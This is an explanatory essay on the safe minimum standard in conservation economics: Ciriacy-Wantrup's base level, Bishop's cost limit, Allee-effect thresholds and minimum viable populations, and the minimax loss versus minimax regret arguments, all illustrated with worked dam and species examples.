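# The safe minimum standard: preserving a species or resource unless the cost is intolerable

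## What the safe minimum standard is and where it came from

The safe minimum standard is a rule from resource economics for decisions that could permanently destroy a species or another renewable resource. A society that follows it preserves enough of the resource to make its survival very likely, unless the cost of doing so is intolerably high. Economists devised the rule for cases where nobody knows what the resource will be worth to later generations. Endangered plants and animals are the usual examples, though the rule's originator also applied it to farmland and water quality.

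*The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, by Bishop and Scott, gives the example of a proposed dam that would cool a river to near the temperature below which a fish living downstream stops spawning. Hydrologists cannot predict whether the water will stay above that temperature, or whether shifting sediment will create new spawning grounds in warmer water. The sure way to save the fish is to leave the dam unbuilt, at the cost of the electricity or irrigation water it would have supplied. Economists call this an opportunity cost, the benefit people forgo because they cannot put a resource to another use. Preservation can also require direct spending, such as on patrols against illegal hunting. Under the safe minimum standard, officials would save the fish unless these costs were intolerable, without first having to put a price on the fish.

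### Ciriacy-Wantrup's base level

The rule goes back to S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup (1906–1980), a German-born agricultural economist at the University of California, who set it out in his 1952 book *Resource Conservation*. Vaughn (1997), in *Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation*, traces his thinking to German farm management, in which maintaining the soil was part of running a farm. Ciriacy-Wantrup was already writing about the permanence of destructive land use in 1938, the year he joined the university.

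Ciriacy-Wantrup started from a difference among renewable resources. Using sunlight today does not reduce the amount available tomorrow, but a herd, a forest or a groundwater basin renews itself only if its users leave enough of it intact. His book defines the critical zone as the range of stock or habitat below which people cannot halt or reverse the decline at acceptable cost. *Dollars and Sense in Conservation* (Ciriacy-Wantrup, 1951), a forty-page circular for farmers based on the book, calls it the "danger zone" and gives the example of the passenger pigeon, which nobody could bring back once its breeding stock had gone. Biologists and economists judge where this zone lies, and a society meets the safe minimum standard by staying out of it.

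The words "at acceptable cost" widen the idea of irreversible loss to include losses that can be undone only at prohibitive cost, as well as those that no later decision can undo. Seidl and Tisdell (2000), in *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard*, point out that Ciriacy-Wantrup mainly had losses of prohibitive cost in mind, and that he thought this kind of irreversibility depended on technology, on what people want and on their institutions. A resource can therefore become too expensive to restore while biological recovery is still possible. This can also change. Ciriacy-Wantrup noted that farmers had abandoned some soils as too expensive to restore, then brought them back into cultivation when crop prices rose.

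Ciriacy-Wantrup justified the standard by comparing a nation to a farmer. A farmer who has to guess at future prices gives up some profit for a plan that he can change later, because the plan with the highest likely profit may bankrupt him if he guesses wrong. A nation that lets its soil or wildlife fall into the critical zone loses the same freedom to adjust, and Ciriacy-Wantrup thought it should guard against "even a remote possibility of national bankruptcy". He added that civilizations had stagnated or perished after becoming too specialized and inflexible, but he cited only the opinion of "serious students" and named no examples.

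He conceded that some of the effort would prove unnecessary. That wasted effort was the true cost of the standard, and he judged it moderate compared with the possible losses and with what countries already spent on defence and preventing epidemics. In a later paper on the California tule elk, he and William Phillips likened the policy to insurance against serious losses that nobody can measure. The public chooses its premiums and cover to minimize the largest possible loss, rather than to maximize a definite gain.

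In practice the standard was to be a physical base level, such as a limit on the bacteria in a river or on annual soil erosion per acre. Officials should use economic calculation to find the cheapest way of reaching that level. Once they had reached it, they could use it again to judge, step by step, whether more conservation would be worth the cost.

### Choosing without probabilities

Ciriacy-Wantrup relied on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and pure uncertainty. Decision-makers face risk when they know the probability of each possible outcome, as with a coin toss, and pure uncertainty when they know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Ciriacy-Wantrup believed that nearly all uncertainty in conservation was of the second kind, and he borrowed from game theory, then a new field, to deal with it. Bishop and Scott quote his description of the standard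 as related to the solution of a two-person game, with "man playing against nature".

An invented version of the dam shows how the main decision rules differ. Suppose the dam would certainly wipe out the fish, doing without the dam costs $60 million, and the fish is either useless or the source of a medicine worth $100 million.

- **Benefit-cost analysis** means choosing the option with the largest expected benefits minus costs, in money terms. An analyst weights each outcome by its probability, and here would save the fish if the chance of the medicine were above 60 percent. Without a probability the analyst cannot finish the sum.
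- **Minimax loss** means choosing the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. Saving the fish loses $60 million at worst and building the dam loses $100 million at worst, so the fish survives. **Maximin** is the same rule with outcomes counted as gains: choose the option whose worst result is best.
- **Minimax regret** means choosing the option whose largest shortfall from the best choice in each state is smallest. If the fish is useless, saving it was a $60 million mistake. If it holds the medicine, building the dam was a $40 million mistake, since saving the fish would have cost $60 million anyway. The larger regret attaches to saving the fish, so the dam goes ahead.

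The two minimax rules give opposite answers here, though neither requires probabilities. Ciriacy-Wantrup spoke of minimizing the maximum possible loss, which is the more protective rule. But this rule is a weaker basis for the standard than it looks, since Ready and Bishop (1991) later showed that its answer depends on which of two equally plausible games is used to model the decision.

### Bishop's cost limit

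Richard Bishop, an agricultural economist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gave the rule the form most economists now know. Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, began with strict minimax loss and found two faults in it. The first was that it is extremely cautious. If the worst conceivable loss from an extinction were $300 million, a strict follower of the rule would have to spend $299,999,999 to prevent it. In practice, people accept some risks when they drive cars, and governments leave some dangers uncovered. The second fault was that game theorists assume the payoff of every outcome is known, but nobody knows what an extinct species would have been worth. If preservation is expensive, one therefore cannot tell whether it has a smaller worst-case loss than extinction.

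Bishop answered both faults by again comparing preservation to insurance, a comparison he credited to Ciriacy-Wantrup's later papers. A homeowner usually buys fire insurance when the premium is small, but may well decide to live with the risk when the premium is unacceptably high. By the same reasoning, a society should preserve a species unless the social costs are unacceptably high. Bishop defined these costs as the development benefits that people forgo, minus whatever benefits of preservation an economist can measure. When the costs are small, both faults matter less. Strict minimax no longer seems fanatical, and the decision-maker can be fairly confident that the worst case is worse under extinction than under preservation, without knowing exactly how bad it is. The argument is weaker when preservation is expensive. Bishop expected such cases to be uncommon, because a remnant population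 is enough to prevent extinction. He estimated that saving the California condor, a giant vulture living on land with promising oil prospects, would cost less than $3 million a year.

Bishop gave no figure for how large a cost is unacceptably large, and he thought economists had no special authority to set one. They could estimate the cost and put it in perspective, but the public, through its institutions, had to decide how much to give up. Bishop (1978) called the level at which costs become excessive a matter of distribution between generations in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, the journal article that made the rule widely known.

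Seidl and Tisdell object that with Bishop's proviso the standard is no longer Ciriacy-Wantrup's rule. In the 1963 edition of his book, Ciriacy-Wantrup called the standard a base level that "should actually be realized under all conditions", with no exemption for expensive cases. They also object that later writers used benefit-cost analysis to decide when the cost was excessive, although Bishop himself placed that judgment outside economics. Some of these writers reduced the standard to a way of identifying cases that need more careful analysis. On Seidl and Tisdell's reading, economists should help a society find the cheapest way to meet the standard, but the public should decide through deliberation whether to have one.

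Bishop and Scott read the same book differently. Because Ciriacy-Wantrup called the standard "an objective of conservation policy", they infer that other objectives could sometimes take precedence. They suspect most of the rule's advocates could imagine circumstances in which society ought to let a species go extinct.

The wording favors Seidl and Tisdell's reading. "Under all conditions" is explicit, while Bishop and Scott's inference rests on the indefinite article, and a policy can have several objectives of which one is fixed. Other evidence makes the difference between Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop look smaller. In the 1951 circular, Ciriacy-Wantrup wrote only that the standard "should be striven for under all conditions as the first step", which is weaker than requiring society to achieve it. He also read and commented on a draft of Bishop's 1977 paper, though this does not prove he agreed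 with it. More important, he could accept an unconditional rule because he thought the costs were moderate. Seidl and Tisdell themselves doubt that this is still true, now that environmental damage is greater and problems cross borders. Defending the standard even at very high cost therefore requires an argument that Ciriacy-Wantrup did not provide.

The cost limit is therefore best seen as Bishop's addition, and the version that includes it has largely replaced the older one. In a profile of Ciriacy-Wantrup, Vaughn states the rule with the exception for unacceptably large costs and does not mention that the exception came later.

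### What the rule's advocates agree on

Bishop and Scott set out three premises that advocates share, whatever their views on the cost limit. The first is that irreversible harm to the environment may cause large or even disastrous losses. Every extinction removes something that might one day prove useful, and it is hard to predict which species will. Bishop noted that some American states paid bounties for killing horseshoe crabs before medical researchers became interested in using the animal to detect bacterial toxins. Species also support one another and the crops people eat, so an extinction could cause losses well beyond the species that disappears.

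The economists David Simpson and Amy Craft challenged this premise in 1996. They estimated that one additional species was worth about $33,000 to pharmaceutical research, and that losing a quarter of all species would cost $111 billion, or about 0.01 percent of projected gross world product. Because there are so many species, they reasoned, losing a few would hardly affect drug companies. Bishop and Scott answer that the estimate leaves out farming, energy and every life-support function, and that it assumes one drug can easily replace another. In a later paper, Craft and Simpson found that the value of a species depended heavily on the choice of model. Large losses therefore remain possible, though not necessarily likely, and the first premise requires only that they be possible.

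The second premise is that nobody knows whether the large losses will occur, and that this ignorance is at least as severe as pure uncertainty, in which the probabilities are unknown. If analysts had reliable probabilities, they could include the possible losses in a benefit-cost calculation, and the rule would have little purpose.

The third premise is fairness between generations. Extinction leaves later generations with the uncertainty, while the cost of preservation falls, at least at first, on people alive now. Advocates hold that economists should openly take account of this division. Many of their colleagues regard fairness as a matter for politics and prefer to confine economic analysis to efficiency. Unlike the other two premises, this one is a value judgment, so evidence about species cannot settle it. Fairness can also count against preservation, since a very expensive rescue could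 be unfair to the people who have to pay for it.

### Goals and regulations

Some economists distrust the rule because of its name. To an environmental economist, a "standard" suggests command and control, in which a regulator prescribes equipment or bans certain acts. Most think this is a costly way to cut pollution compared with taxes or tradable permits. Bishop and Scott reply that the safe minimum standard is a goal, like a cap on a continent's total sulphur dioxide emissions, rather than a rule about the technology in each power plant. They suggest that "safe minimum state" would have been a better name. A government could pursue the goal by paying landowners or by taxing or prohibiting harmful uses, whichever cost least. Governments have protected species largely by prohibiting people from killing them, trading them or altering their habitat, and Bishop and Scott allow that this may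 sometimes be the cheapest method.

Ciriacy-Wantrup himself somewhat blurred the line between ruling out an outcome and commanding an action. In his 1951 circular, he defined the standard in two ways. One was by results, such as keeping the percentage of forest that burns below a set level. The other was by required practices, such as ploughing along the contour or leaving a set number of seed trees on each acre, and by bans on certain fishing methods. According to Seidl and Tisdell, he came to think practices were usually more workable than a single number because the conditions that endanger a resource vary so much. A farmer told to plough along the contour is being given a command, even if its purpose is only to keep the soil out of the critical zone.

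## Where the minimum is set

To apply the rule, officials have to judge where the critical zone begins. The clearest reason for an animal population to have such a zone is that low numbers can themselves cause decline. Animals in a sparse population may fail to find mates or be too few to fend off predators, so each leaves fewer surviving young as the population shrinks. Ecologists call this the Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who described it in the 1930s.

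### A population with a tipping level

A common model of the effect is

dN/dt = rN(N/A − 1)(1 − N/K) − H

Here N is the number of animals and t is time in years, so dN/dt is the yearly change in numbers. K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the habitat can support. A is the Allee threshold, below which deaths outnumber births. H is the number of animals people take each year. r determines how fast the population grows or shrinks without a harvest, and a very small population shrinks by about a fraction r each year. Without a harvest, the population grows when N is between A and K and shrinks when N is below A or above K.

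If r = 0.1, A = 50 and K = 500, an unharvested population of 60 grows by about one animal a year and slowly recovers, while a population of 40 shrinks by about 0.7 a year and dies out. If people take two animals a year, the population of 60 still produces a surplus of one, so it falls by about one in the first year and then faster, because each loss lowers the next year's surplus. After about seven years it drops below 50, and from then on a hunting ban comes too late. The harvest has raised the tipping level from 50 to about 67. The same harvest would barely affect a large population, since a population of 340 grows by more than 60 a year.

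Gültekin, Eskin and Yazıcıoğlu (2020), in *Deterministic and Stochastic Research of Cubic Population Model with Harvesting*, found the same shift in a smaller example, where a fixed harvest raised the tipping level from 10 to 15. They also modelled a weak Allee effect, in which growth slows at low numbers but never turns negative, so the population has no tipping level of its own. A fixed harvest gave it one, but harvesting a constant share of the animals did not, at the rate they tried. The tipping level therefore depends partly on how people harvest, and a quota that stays the same while the stock falls is especially dangerous.

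Thresholds can also change over time. Yoshioka (2026), in *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect*, modelled a population that collapses because its Allee threshold shifts. He applied the model to the membership of Japan's inland fisheries cooperatives, rather than to fish, and reproduced its rise and fall between 1963 and 2023. For conservation, this implies that a standard set safely today may later lie inside the critical zone.

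### Minimum viable population

The equation leaves out chance. One drought, or a run of male births, could push 60 animals below 50 even without any harvest. Biologists therefore speak of a minimum viable population, the smallest population that has a stated probability of surviving for a stated period. In 1981 the biologist Mark Shaffer set these at 99 percent and 1,000 years. The National Academies' *Making ESA Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty*, a chapter on the US Endangered Species Act (ESA), cites his definition without endorsing it. The committee sees merit in it because people can apply it consistently and say exactly what they disagree with.

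Biology cannot determine the 99 percent in Shaffer's definition. In 1991 Georgina Mace and Russell Lande proposed classing a species as vulnerable if it had a 10 percent chance of extinction within 100 years. If the risk is steady over time, Shaffer's definition allows only about 0.1 percent per century, one-hundredth as much. Choosing between these figures means deciding how much risk to leave to later generations and how much to pay to reduce it. The choice of period is partly scientific, because long-lived animals and slow habitat cycles call for longer forecasts, and partly social. The period must have some limit because every species eventually dies out.

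Because biologists seldom have the data for such forecasts, many fall back on the 50/500 rule, which Franklin proposed in 1980. Its numbers refer to effective population size, the size of an idealized, randomly breeding population that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one does. An effective size of 50 is meant to prevent rapid inbreeding in the short term, and 500 is meant to preserve enough variation for the population to adapt in the long term.

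Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, proposed doubling both numbers, to 100 and 1,000. According to *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, a study of chimpanzees in Guinea-Bissau, the figure of 100 is meant to limit the loss of fitness from inbreeding to 10 percent over five generations. Other geneticists argue that 50 and 500 are sufficient.

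The actual population must be much larger than the effective size, because many animals leave few or no offspring. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites a suggestion that it should be five to ten times larger, so an effective size of 1,000 means 5,000 to 10,000 animals. The same paper cites an average minimum viable population of 7,316 adults across 102 vertebrate populations. Bradshaw (2014), in *We're sorry, but 50/500 is still too few*, concluded that managers who do not aim for thousands of animals are, intentionally or not, managing for extinction.

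A population can fail these tests without being about to disappear. The otters of England and Wales are expanding, yet *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation* puts their effective size clearly below 500. The shortfall raises concern about their capacity to adapt, but it is weaker evidence of a tipping level than a growth rate that has turned negative. Seidl and Tisdell doubt that any general number can set the minimum, because each population faces its own mix of genetic, demographic and environmental hazards and would need its own analysis. They therefore think that in most cases nobody can determine a minimum viable population.

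### Biological and economic irreversibility

In the invented example, the 45 animals will die out without human help. The loss is still biologically reversible, because breeders could release ten captive-bred animals to bring the population back above the threshold, much as captive breeding later supplied California condors for release. It becomes biologically irreversible only when no breeding stock remains.

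A decline usually becomes economically irreversible before it becomes biologically irreversible. Suppose the people who take two animals a year depend on the harvest, and stopping them would cost more than the society is willing to pay. The decline then becomes irreversible in practice at 67 animals, though the biological tipping level is still 50.

Seidl and Tisdell place the critical zone in a band just above this economic threshold, and the safe minimum standard at the top of the band. The band is there because nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. The threshold also shifts with how fast and complete a recovery people want, since a quick recovery costs more. They criticize several later economists for assuming that analysts can calculate the threshold and that society can then safely approach it.

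### How wide the margin should be

Pannell (2012), in *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making*, argued that managers should not treat an uncertain threshold as a cliff edge, because the probabilities are spread over a range of possible values and the risk therefore changes gradually.

Suppose the tipping level is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 100 animals, and losing the population would cost $60 million. Each extra animal kept between those levels cuts the chance of collapse by one in 60, which is worth $1 million. If keeping an extra animal costs $500,000, the society should maintain all 100. If the tipping level could instead be anywhere between 40 and 340, each extra animal cuts the risk by only one in 300, which is worth $200,000. On this calculation, keeping any animals beyond the first 40 is not worth the cost.

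More uncertainty can justify a smaller margin as well as a larger one. Diekert, an economist who studies shared resources with tipping points, cites models with both results and attributes the difference to the trade-off between the cost of control and the gain from reducing risk. Calculating the margin also requires probabilities, which advocates of the safe minimum standard say are missing. Someone who knows only the range in which the tipping point lies can rule out collapse by staying above the top of that range, but the wider the range, the more likely the cost is to be intolerable.

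There is also a practical objection to publishing any minimum, which works as a floor only if officials normally aim well above it. The ecologist Mark Schwartz, reviewing Pertoldi in *On the brink between extinction and persistence*, warned that minimum viable populations encourage managers to let numbers fall to the minimum, where mistakes are especially harmful. American recovery plans offer some support for his worry. The National Academies committee cites a survey in which 15 of 54 listed species with known numbers had recovery goals at or below their existing populations.

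### When the best plan stops at the edge

Most defences of the rule depart from the usual economic goal of maximizing expected welfare. In *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems*, Margolis and Nævdal (2004; journal version 2008) proved that this goal sometimes leads to the same rule. In their model, a harmful quantity, such as pollution in a lake, builds up over time. There is no danger below a known level. Above that level, a catastrophe can happen at any moment, and it becomes more likely the more has built up. The catastrophe happens once and causes damage every year afterwards.

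The best plan is to let pollution rise to the edge and hold it there forever if

yearly damage ≥ C + mρ(ρ + δ)/λ

C is the yearly cost of holding pollution at the edge, and m is the cost of cutting emissions by one more unit at that point. The planner discounts future costs and benefits at the rate ρ, and the lake cleans itself at the rate δ. The symbol λ measures how steeply the yearly risk of catastrophe rises just past the edge.

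Suppose stopping at the edge costs $10 million a year, the last unit of restraint costs $2 million, ρ is 4 percent and δ is 6 percent. If each unit of pollution past the edge adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, stopping there is best when the catastrophe would cause at least $18 million of damage a year. If each unit adds only 0.01 points, that threshold rises to $90 million, and it grows without limit as the added risk per unit, λ, approaches zero. When the risk starts that gradually, some risk is always worth taking, because the first small step past the edge saves money and adds almost no danger. This holds even if the danger climbs steeply further on.

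To apply the proof, a regulator who knows the costs of restraint needs only lower bounds on the damage and on λ. If the inequality holds at those bounds, the standard is the best policy, even though the true probability of catastrophe is unknown. The result also holds if there is a natural background risk that people cannot influence. The standard then means adding no further risk, which Margolis and Nævdal consider close to the idea of a minimum viable population.

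But both lower bounds can be hard to find. Bishop objected to minimax loss because nobody knows what an extinct species would have been worth, and a lower bound on the damage requires some of that knowledge. The location of the edge can also be uncertain. Margolis and Nævdal suggest that the planner should then treat the lowest possible location as the edge and adjust the risk accordingly. But if the true edge is equally likely to be anywhere in a range, the adjusted risk rises from zero very gradually, because at first the planner has probably not crossed the edge. Their theorem then implies that some risk is worth taking. Their argument is strongest where the edge is sharp and its location is well known, which is not true of many of the cases that worry conservationists.

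### Which thresholds can last

A population can be above its minimum today and already be on course to fall below it. Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, deals with this problem. An analyst states the limits a system must stay within, then looks for the starting points from which at least one course of action can keep it within all of them indefinitely. The analyst does not try to find the best course.

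In *Viability Analysis of Management Frameworks for Fisheries*, Eisenack, Scheffran and Kropp applied the theory to a fishery with a minimum stock to protect the fish and a minimum catch to protect jobs and food supplies. The growth equation from earlier in this section shows how such limits interact. Suppose a community wants at least 100 animals and a catch of at least 20 a year. With 130 animals it meets both limits, but the population produces only about 15 a year, so numbers fall until the community can no longer meet both. Sustaining the catch requires about 147 animals, so that is the community's real minimum, though nothing irreversible happens to the animals at that level.

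Eisenack and colleagues stress that the limits are value judgements. Their model also shows how political bargaining can reduce a safety margin. In the model, scientists recommend a total catch, and fishing groups then bargain for more at some cost to themselves. As long as fishing is profitable and the recommendation is strict enough to matter, the agreed catch is higher than the scientists advised.

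Gajardo, Hermosilla and Picarelli (2021), in *On the Set of Robust Sustainable Thresholds for Uncertain Control Systems*, started instead from the present state of a resource and asked which combinations of limits a manager could keep under every scenario on a list. For example, if bad years could halve the growth of the 130 animals, a manager who wanted to keep all 130 could promise a catch of about seven a year instead of 15. A small set of sustainable limits is a sign that the resource is already vulnerable.

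This approach suits pure uncertainty because it needs a list of possible scenarios but no probabilities. It is also demanding, because Gajardo and colleagues require a single plan, fixed in advance, that works in every scenario, whereas a manager who can cut the catch after a bad year may be able to keep higher limits. The approach offers no protection against scenarios left off the list.

### A finite penalty for collapse

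Viability theory takes the limits as given. Kirk (2025), in *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, asked when a self-interested player would respect them. In his game, one party extracts value from another that cannot leave, such as a powerful state demanding tribute from a client state. Extracting too much can cause a permanent collapse. Kirk proved that a finite penalty for collapse is enough to make the safe action better than any risky one.

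The proof compares the payoffs from a single period. If every payoff is between a $10 million loss and a $10 million gain, a player can gain at most $20 million by taking the risk. If every risky action carries at least a 1 percent chance of collapse, a penalty above $2 billion outweighs that gain. If the minimum chance is 0.01 percent, the penalty has to exceed $200 billion.

Kirk's proof assumes that payoffs are bounded, that a completely safe action is always available, and that the chance of collapse from any unsafe action stays above some fixed minimum. The third assumption rarely holds for a natural resource, because people can usually go slightly past the safe limit and add only a little risk. In that case, no finite penalty deters every small overstep. In Margolis and Nævdal's lake example, the risk just past the limit is close to zero, so Kirk's proof does not apply, although stopping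 at the limit may still be the best plan.

### Planetary boundaries as standards

Some researchers want to apply the rule to the whole planet. Environmental scientists have proposed nine planetary boundaries, limits on processes such as biodiversity loss within which they think humanity can operate safely. Mavrommati, Bithas and colleagues proposed building these into the safe minimum standard in their 2016 essay *Integration of ecological–biological thresholds in conservation decision making*. Economists would then weigh costs and benefits only among options that stay inside the boundaries. They favour the original rule over Bishop's because, they argue, the cost limit lets the present generation's interests decide.

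The argument depends on comparing the total welfare of all generations on two paths. On the first, every generation inherits enough genetic diversity. On the second, diversity falls below a critical level and the welfare of some later generations drops towards zero. Over enough generations, total welfare is higher on the first path, whatever future people want.

The conclusion follows, but only from the assumption that crossing the boundary is disastrous, which is the point in doubt. Mavrommati and colleagues use an imprecise example, a boundary of one extinction per million species a year with an uncertainty range that extends to ten. They do not defend that number, and they acknowledge that scientists still disagree about how to measure biodiversity loss. A global extinction rate is also hard to turn into a decision about a single dam or forest.

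The planetary boundaries resemble safe minimum standards in form. Crossing one raises the chance of passing a tipping point without making it certain, so a boundary marks the start of a danger zone, as the top of Seidl and Tisdell's band does. The comparison works best when there is good evidence of a tipping point and the boundary is set on a quantity that governments can control. It works poorly for the extinction rate. By the essay's count, humanity had crossed four of the nine boundaries, so for those the task was to return to safety, which can cost far more than staying there.

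### No threshold, or one found by crossing it

A population with only a weak Allee effect has no tipping level, but bad luck can still wipe it out when it is small. Its risk of extinction rises smoothly as it shrinks. Officials can still set a minimum, but where they set it depends entirely on how much risk they choose to accept, and they can no longer claim that it is a natural threshold.

Laws can create a threshold where there is no natural one. Margolis and Nævdal give the example of the US Clean Air Act, under which local authorities risk losing control over economic development if pollution passes a federal limit. Even if the health risk rises smoothly, the consequences for local officials change abruptly at the limit, so it may make sense for them to stop there.

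In other cases a threshold exists, but people find it only by crossing it. *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod* (Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen, 2022) used data from 1959 to 2017 on a cod stock south of Newfoundland to fit four models of how the number of young fish depends on the weight of spawning adults, adding the data one year at a time. With data only up to 1965, the evidence for an Allee effect was weak at best. Once the spawning stock fell to low levels in the 1970s, the estimated probability of an Allee effect rose above 90 percent and soon reached 100 percent.

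Perälä and colleagues put the threshold at 86,000 to 90,000 tonnes of spawning fish in their main estimates. Below this level, recovery weakens, though the stock may still grow. When they halved the largest values the models allowed, the estimates fell to 62,000 to 65,000 tonnes. The Canadian government's limit for the stock was 66,000 tonnes, just above these lower estimates but far below the main ones. Perälä and colleagues advise keeping stocks well above the levels at which Allee effects begin.

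Evidence from similar populations can help before a stock collapses. An earlier analysis found Allee effects in four of nine Atlantic herring populations, which is reason enough to take the possibility seriously in a tenth. No such evidence exists for a resource that is the only one of its kind. Seidl and Tisdell note that communities sharing a resource often restrict how, when and where people may harvest it, instead of setting a total quantity. This method does not depend on locating the threshold. A closed spawning season protects fish whether the danger begins at 60,000 tonnes or 90,000, but only a count of the fish can show whether it protects enough of them.

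## Does minimax reasoning support preservation?

A society that knows where the critical zone begins still needs a reason to pay to stay out of it. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop started from minimax loss, the rule of choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss. This rule favours preservation in the kind of case they had in mind, but in other cases that look just as realistic, it favours allowing extinction however little preservation costs.

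### The insurance game and the lottery game

Economists model the decision whether to preserve as a game against nature. A society chooses an option without knowing the state of the world, and the option and the state together determine its loss. Suppose preserving a species costs $10 million, and the species might provide the cure for a disease that would otherwise do $100 million of damage.

In the insurance game, scientists know that the species holds the cure, but nobody knows whether the disease will come. The losses, in millions of dollars, are:

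| | Disease comes | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Let the species go extinct | 100 | 0 |
| Preserve the species | 10 | 10 |

Extinction can cause a loss of $100 million, while preservation never causes a loss of more than $10 million, so the minimax loss rule favors preserving the species. Bishop relied on a game of this kind in his 1978 article.

Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, set a second game beside it that they considered equally plausible. In this lottery game people are certain to face the disease, and nobody knows whether the species holds the cure. Preserving it is like buying a ticket that may turn out to be worthless:

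| | Species holds the cure | Species holds no cure |
|---|---|---|
| Let the species go extinct | 100 | 100 |
| Preserve the species | 10 | 110 |

If the species goes extinct, the disease does $100 million of damage. If the society spends $10 million to preserve the species and it turns out to hold no cure, the society suffers the same damage and loses $110 million in total. Preservation therefore has the larger worst-case loss, so the minimax loss rule favors letting the species go extinct.

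Changing the amounts does not help. If preservation costs X and the disease causes damage Y, the worst loss is Y under extinction and Y + X under preservation. Minimax loss therefore favors extinction even if preservation costs one cent and the disease would kill millions of people. If preservation were free, the worst losses would be equal and the rule would favor neither option, although preserving the species could only help. By the same reasoning, a government should never pay for research into an existing disease if the research might fail. Bishop's cost limit cannot turn the recommendation for extinction into one for preservation, because it only releases a society from preservation that is too expensive.

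In many real cases, people know neither whether the disease will come nor whether the species holds the cure. Combining the two uncertainties gives:

| | Disease, cure | Disease, no cure | No disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the species go extinct | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Preserve the species | 10 | 110 | 10 |

The largest loss is $100 million under extinction and $110 million under preservation, so the minimax loss rule again favours extinction. It favoured preservation in the insurance game only because the cure was certain to work. Bishop had earlier used game theory to argue for the safe minimum standard, but he and Ready concluded that game theory cannot justify it, though they found the standard intuitively appealing.

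Bishop's 1977 paper gives examples of both kinds. Medical researchers were interested in the desert pupfish for kidney disease and the armadillo for leprosy. Both diseases already existed, so preserving these animals for their medical promise was like buying a lottery ticket. Preserving wild relatives of crops is closer to buying insurance, since breeders had already found valuable genes in wild potatoes and tomatoes but could not foresee the weather in which farmers would need them.

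Sometimes the difference comes only from how losses are counted. In the earlier dam example, minimax loss favored saving the fish, at a cost of $60 million, because losing it could mean losing a medicine worth $100 million. But suppose the medicine would treat an existing disease, and the analyst also counts the damage from that disease. Building the dam then loses $100 million whether or not the fish holds the medicine. Saving the fish loses $60 million if the fish holds the medicine and $160 million if it doesn't. Minimax loss now favors building the dam, although the facts are the same.

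Seidl and Tisdell conclude that the choice between such models depends on values. They add that people may reasonably disagree about which outcomes are possible, and that a single table hides this disagreement.

Smith and Krutilla (1979) soon responded to Bishop's article in the same journal with *Endangered Species, Irreversibilities, and Uncertainty*, and Bishop replied. Krutilla was a leading developer of the benefit-cost approach that Bishop had contrasted with his own, but the two men gave similar practical advice. Krutilla and Anthony Fisher wanted to give preservation the benefit of the doubt because analysts could not measure all its benefits. Bishop restated their criterion as preserving a species unless the measurable social costs were unacceptably large, which is almost his own rule. Game theory was supposed to add a reason for the rule that did not depend on estimates of benefits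 or probabilities, but the lottery game undermines that reason.

### Palmini's case for regret

Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations of the safe minimum standard*, tried to restore the argument by changing the decision rule. He treated the insurance and lottery games as parts of one larger game and attributed the conflicting answers to the minimax loss rule. In his view, this rule does not account for what society loses from a wrong choice. It also violates bonus invariance, a condition from the mathematician John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), which compared the rules for such games by the conditions they meet.

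Bonus invariance means that adding the same gain or loss to every option in one state should not change the choice, because no option avoids it. Suppose a loss of $100 million is added to both options in the insurance game when no disease comes. Extinction then loses $100 million in either state, while preservation loses $10 million if the disease comes and $110 million if it does not. These are the figures in the lottery game. The choice under minimax loss therefore switches from preservation to extinction because of a loss that the society would suffer whichever option it chose.

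Palmini preferred minimax regret, which compares each option with the best choice in the same state. If the disease comes and the species holds the cure, extinction loses $100 million and preservation loses $10 million, so choosing extinction has a regret of $90 million. In every other state, extinction is the better choice, and preservation has a regret equal to the $10 million spent on it.

These regrets are the same in the insurance game, the lottery game and the combined game. The largest regret is Y − X for extinction and X for preservation, so minimax regret preserves the species whenever

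X < Y − X, or X < Y/2

With damage of $100 million, minimax regret implies that the society should preserve the species at any cost below $50 million. In the dam example, saving the fish cost $60 million, so the rule favored building the dam.

Palmini concluded that the regret rule moves the burden of argument from preservationists to developers, and that the standard is not absolute because it depends on the development benefits that people forgo. The regret rule therefore supports a standard closer to Bishop's version than to Ciriacy-Wantrup's base level "under all conditions". But it sets the limit by a ratio, whereas Bishop left the limit to public judgment.

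In a game with two options and two states, minimax regret gives the same answer as treating the states as equally likely. In the insurance game, a 50 percent chance of disease makes the expected loss from extinction $50 million, so preservation is worthwhile at any lower cost, the same halfway point as under minimax regret. With more states, the two rules can give different answers. In the combined game, if disease and cure are independent and each has a 50 percent chance, there is a one-in-four chance that the society will need the cure and the species will provide it. Preservation is then worthwhile only below $25 million, while minimax regret still accepts any cost below $50 million.

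### Options that change the answer

The standard objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change the ranking of the existing ones. This violates a principle given in TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), lecture slides on Milnor's conditions. Under that principle, when an option is added, a decision rule may switch to the new option but should not switch to one it had already rejected.

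The choice can change if the insurance game also includes a larger development that would gain $85 million without the disease and lose $300 million with it. The best result without the disease is then a gain of $85 million, so extinction has a regret of $85 million and preservation a regret of $95 million. If the disease comes, the regrets are $90 million for extinction, zero for preservation and $290 million for the larger development. Extinction now has the smallest maximum regret, at $90 million against $95 million for preservation. Adding the larger development therefore switches the society's choice from preservation to extinction, even though the society rejects that development.

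Adding an option that does very well if the disease comes can shift the choice the other way. Either side could therefore influence a public decision by proposing an alternative it doesn't intend to carry out, which is awkward for a rule meant to restrain developers.

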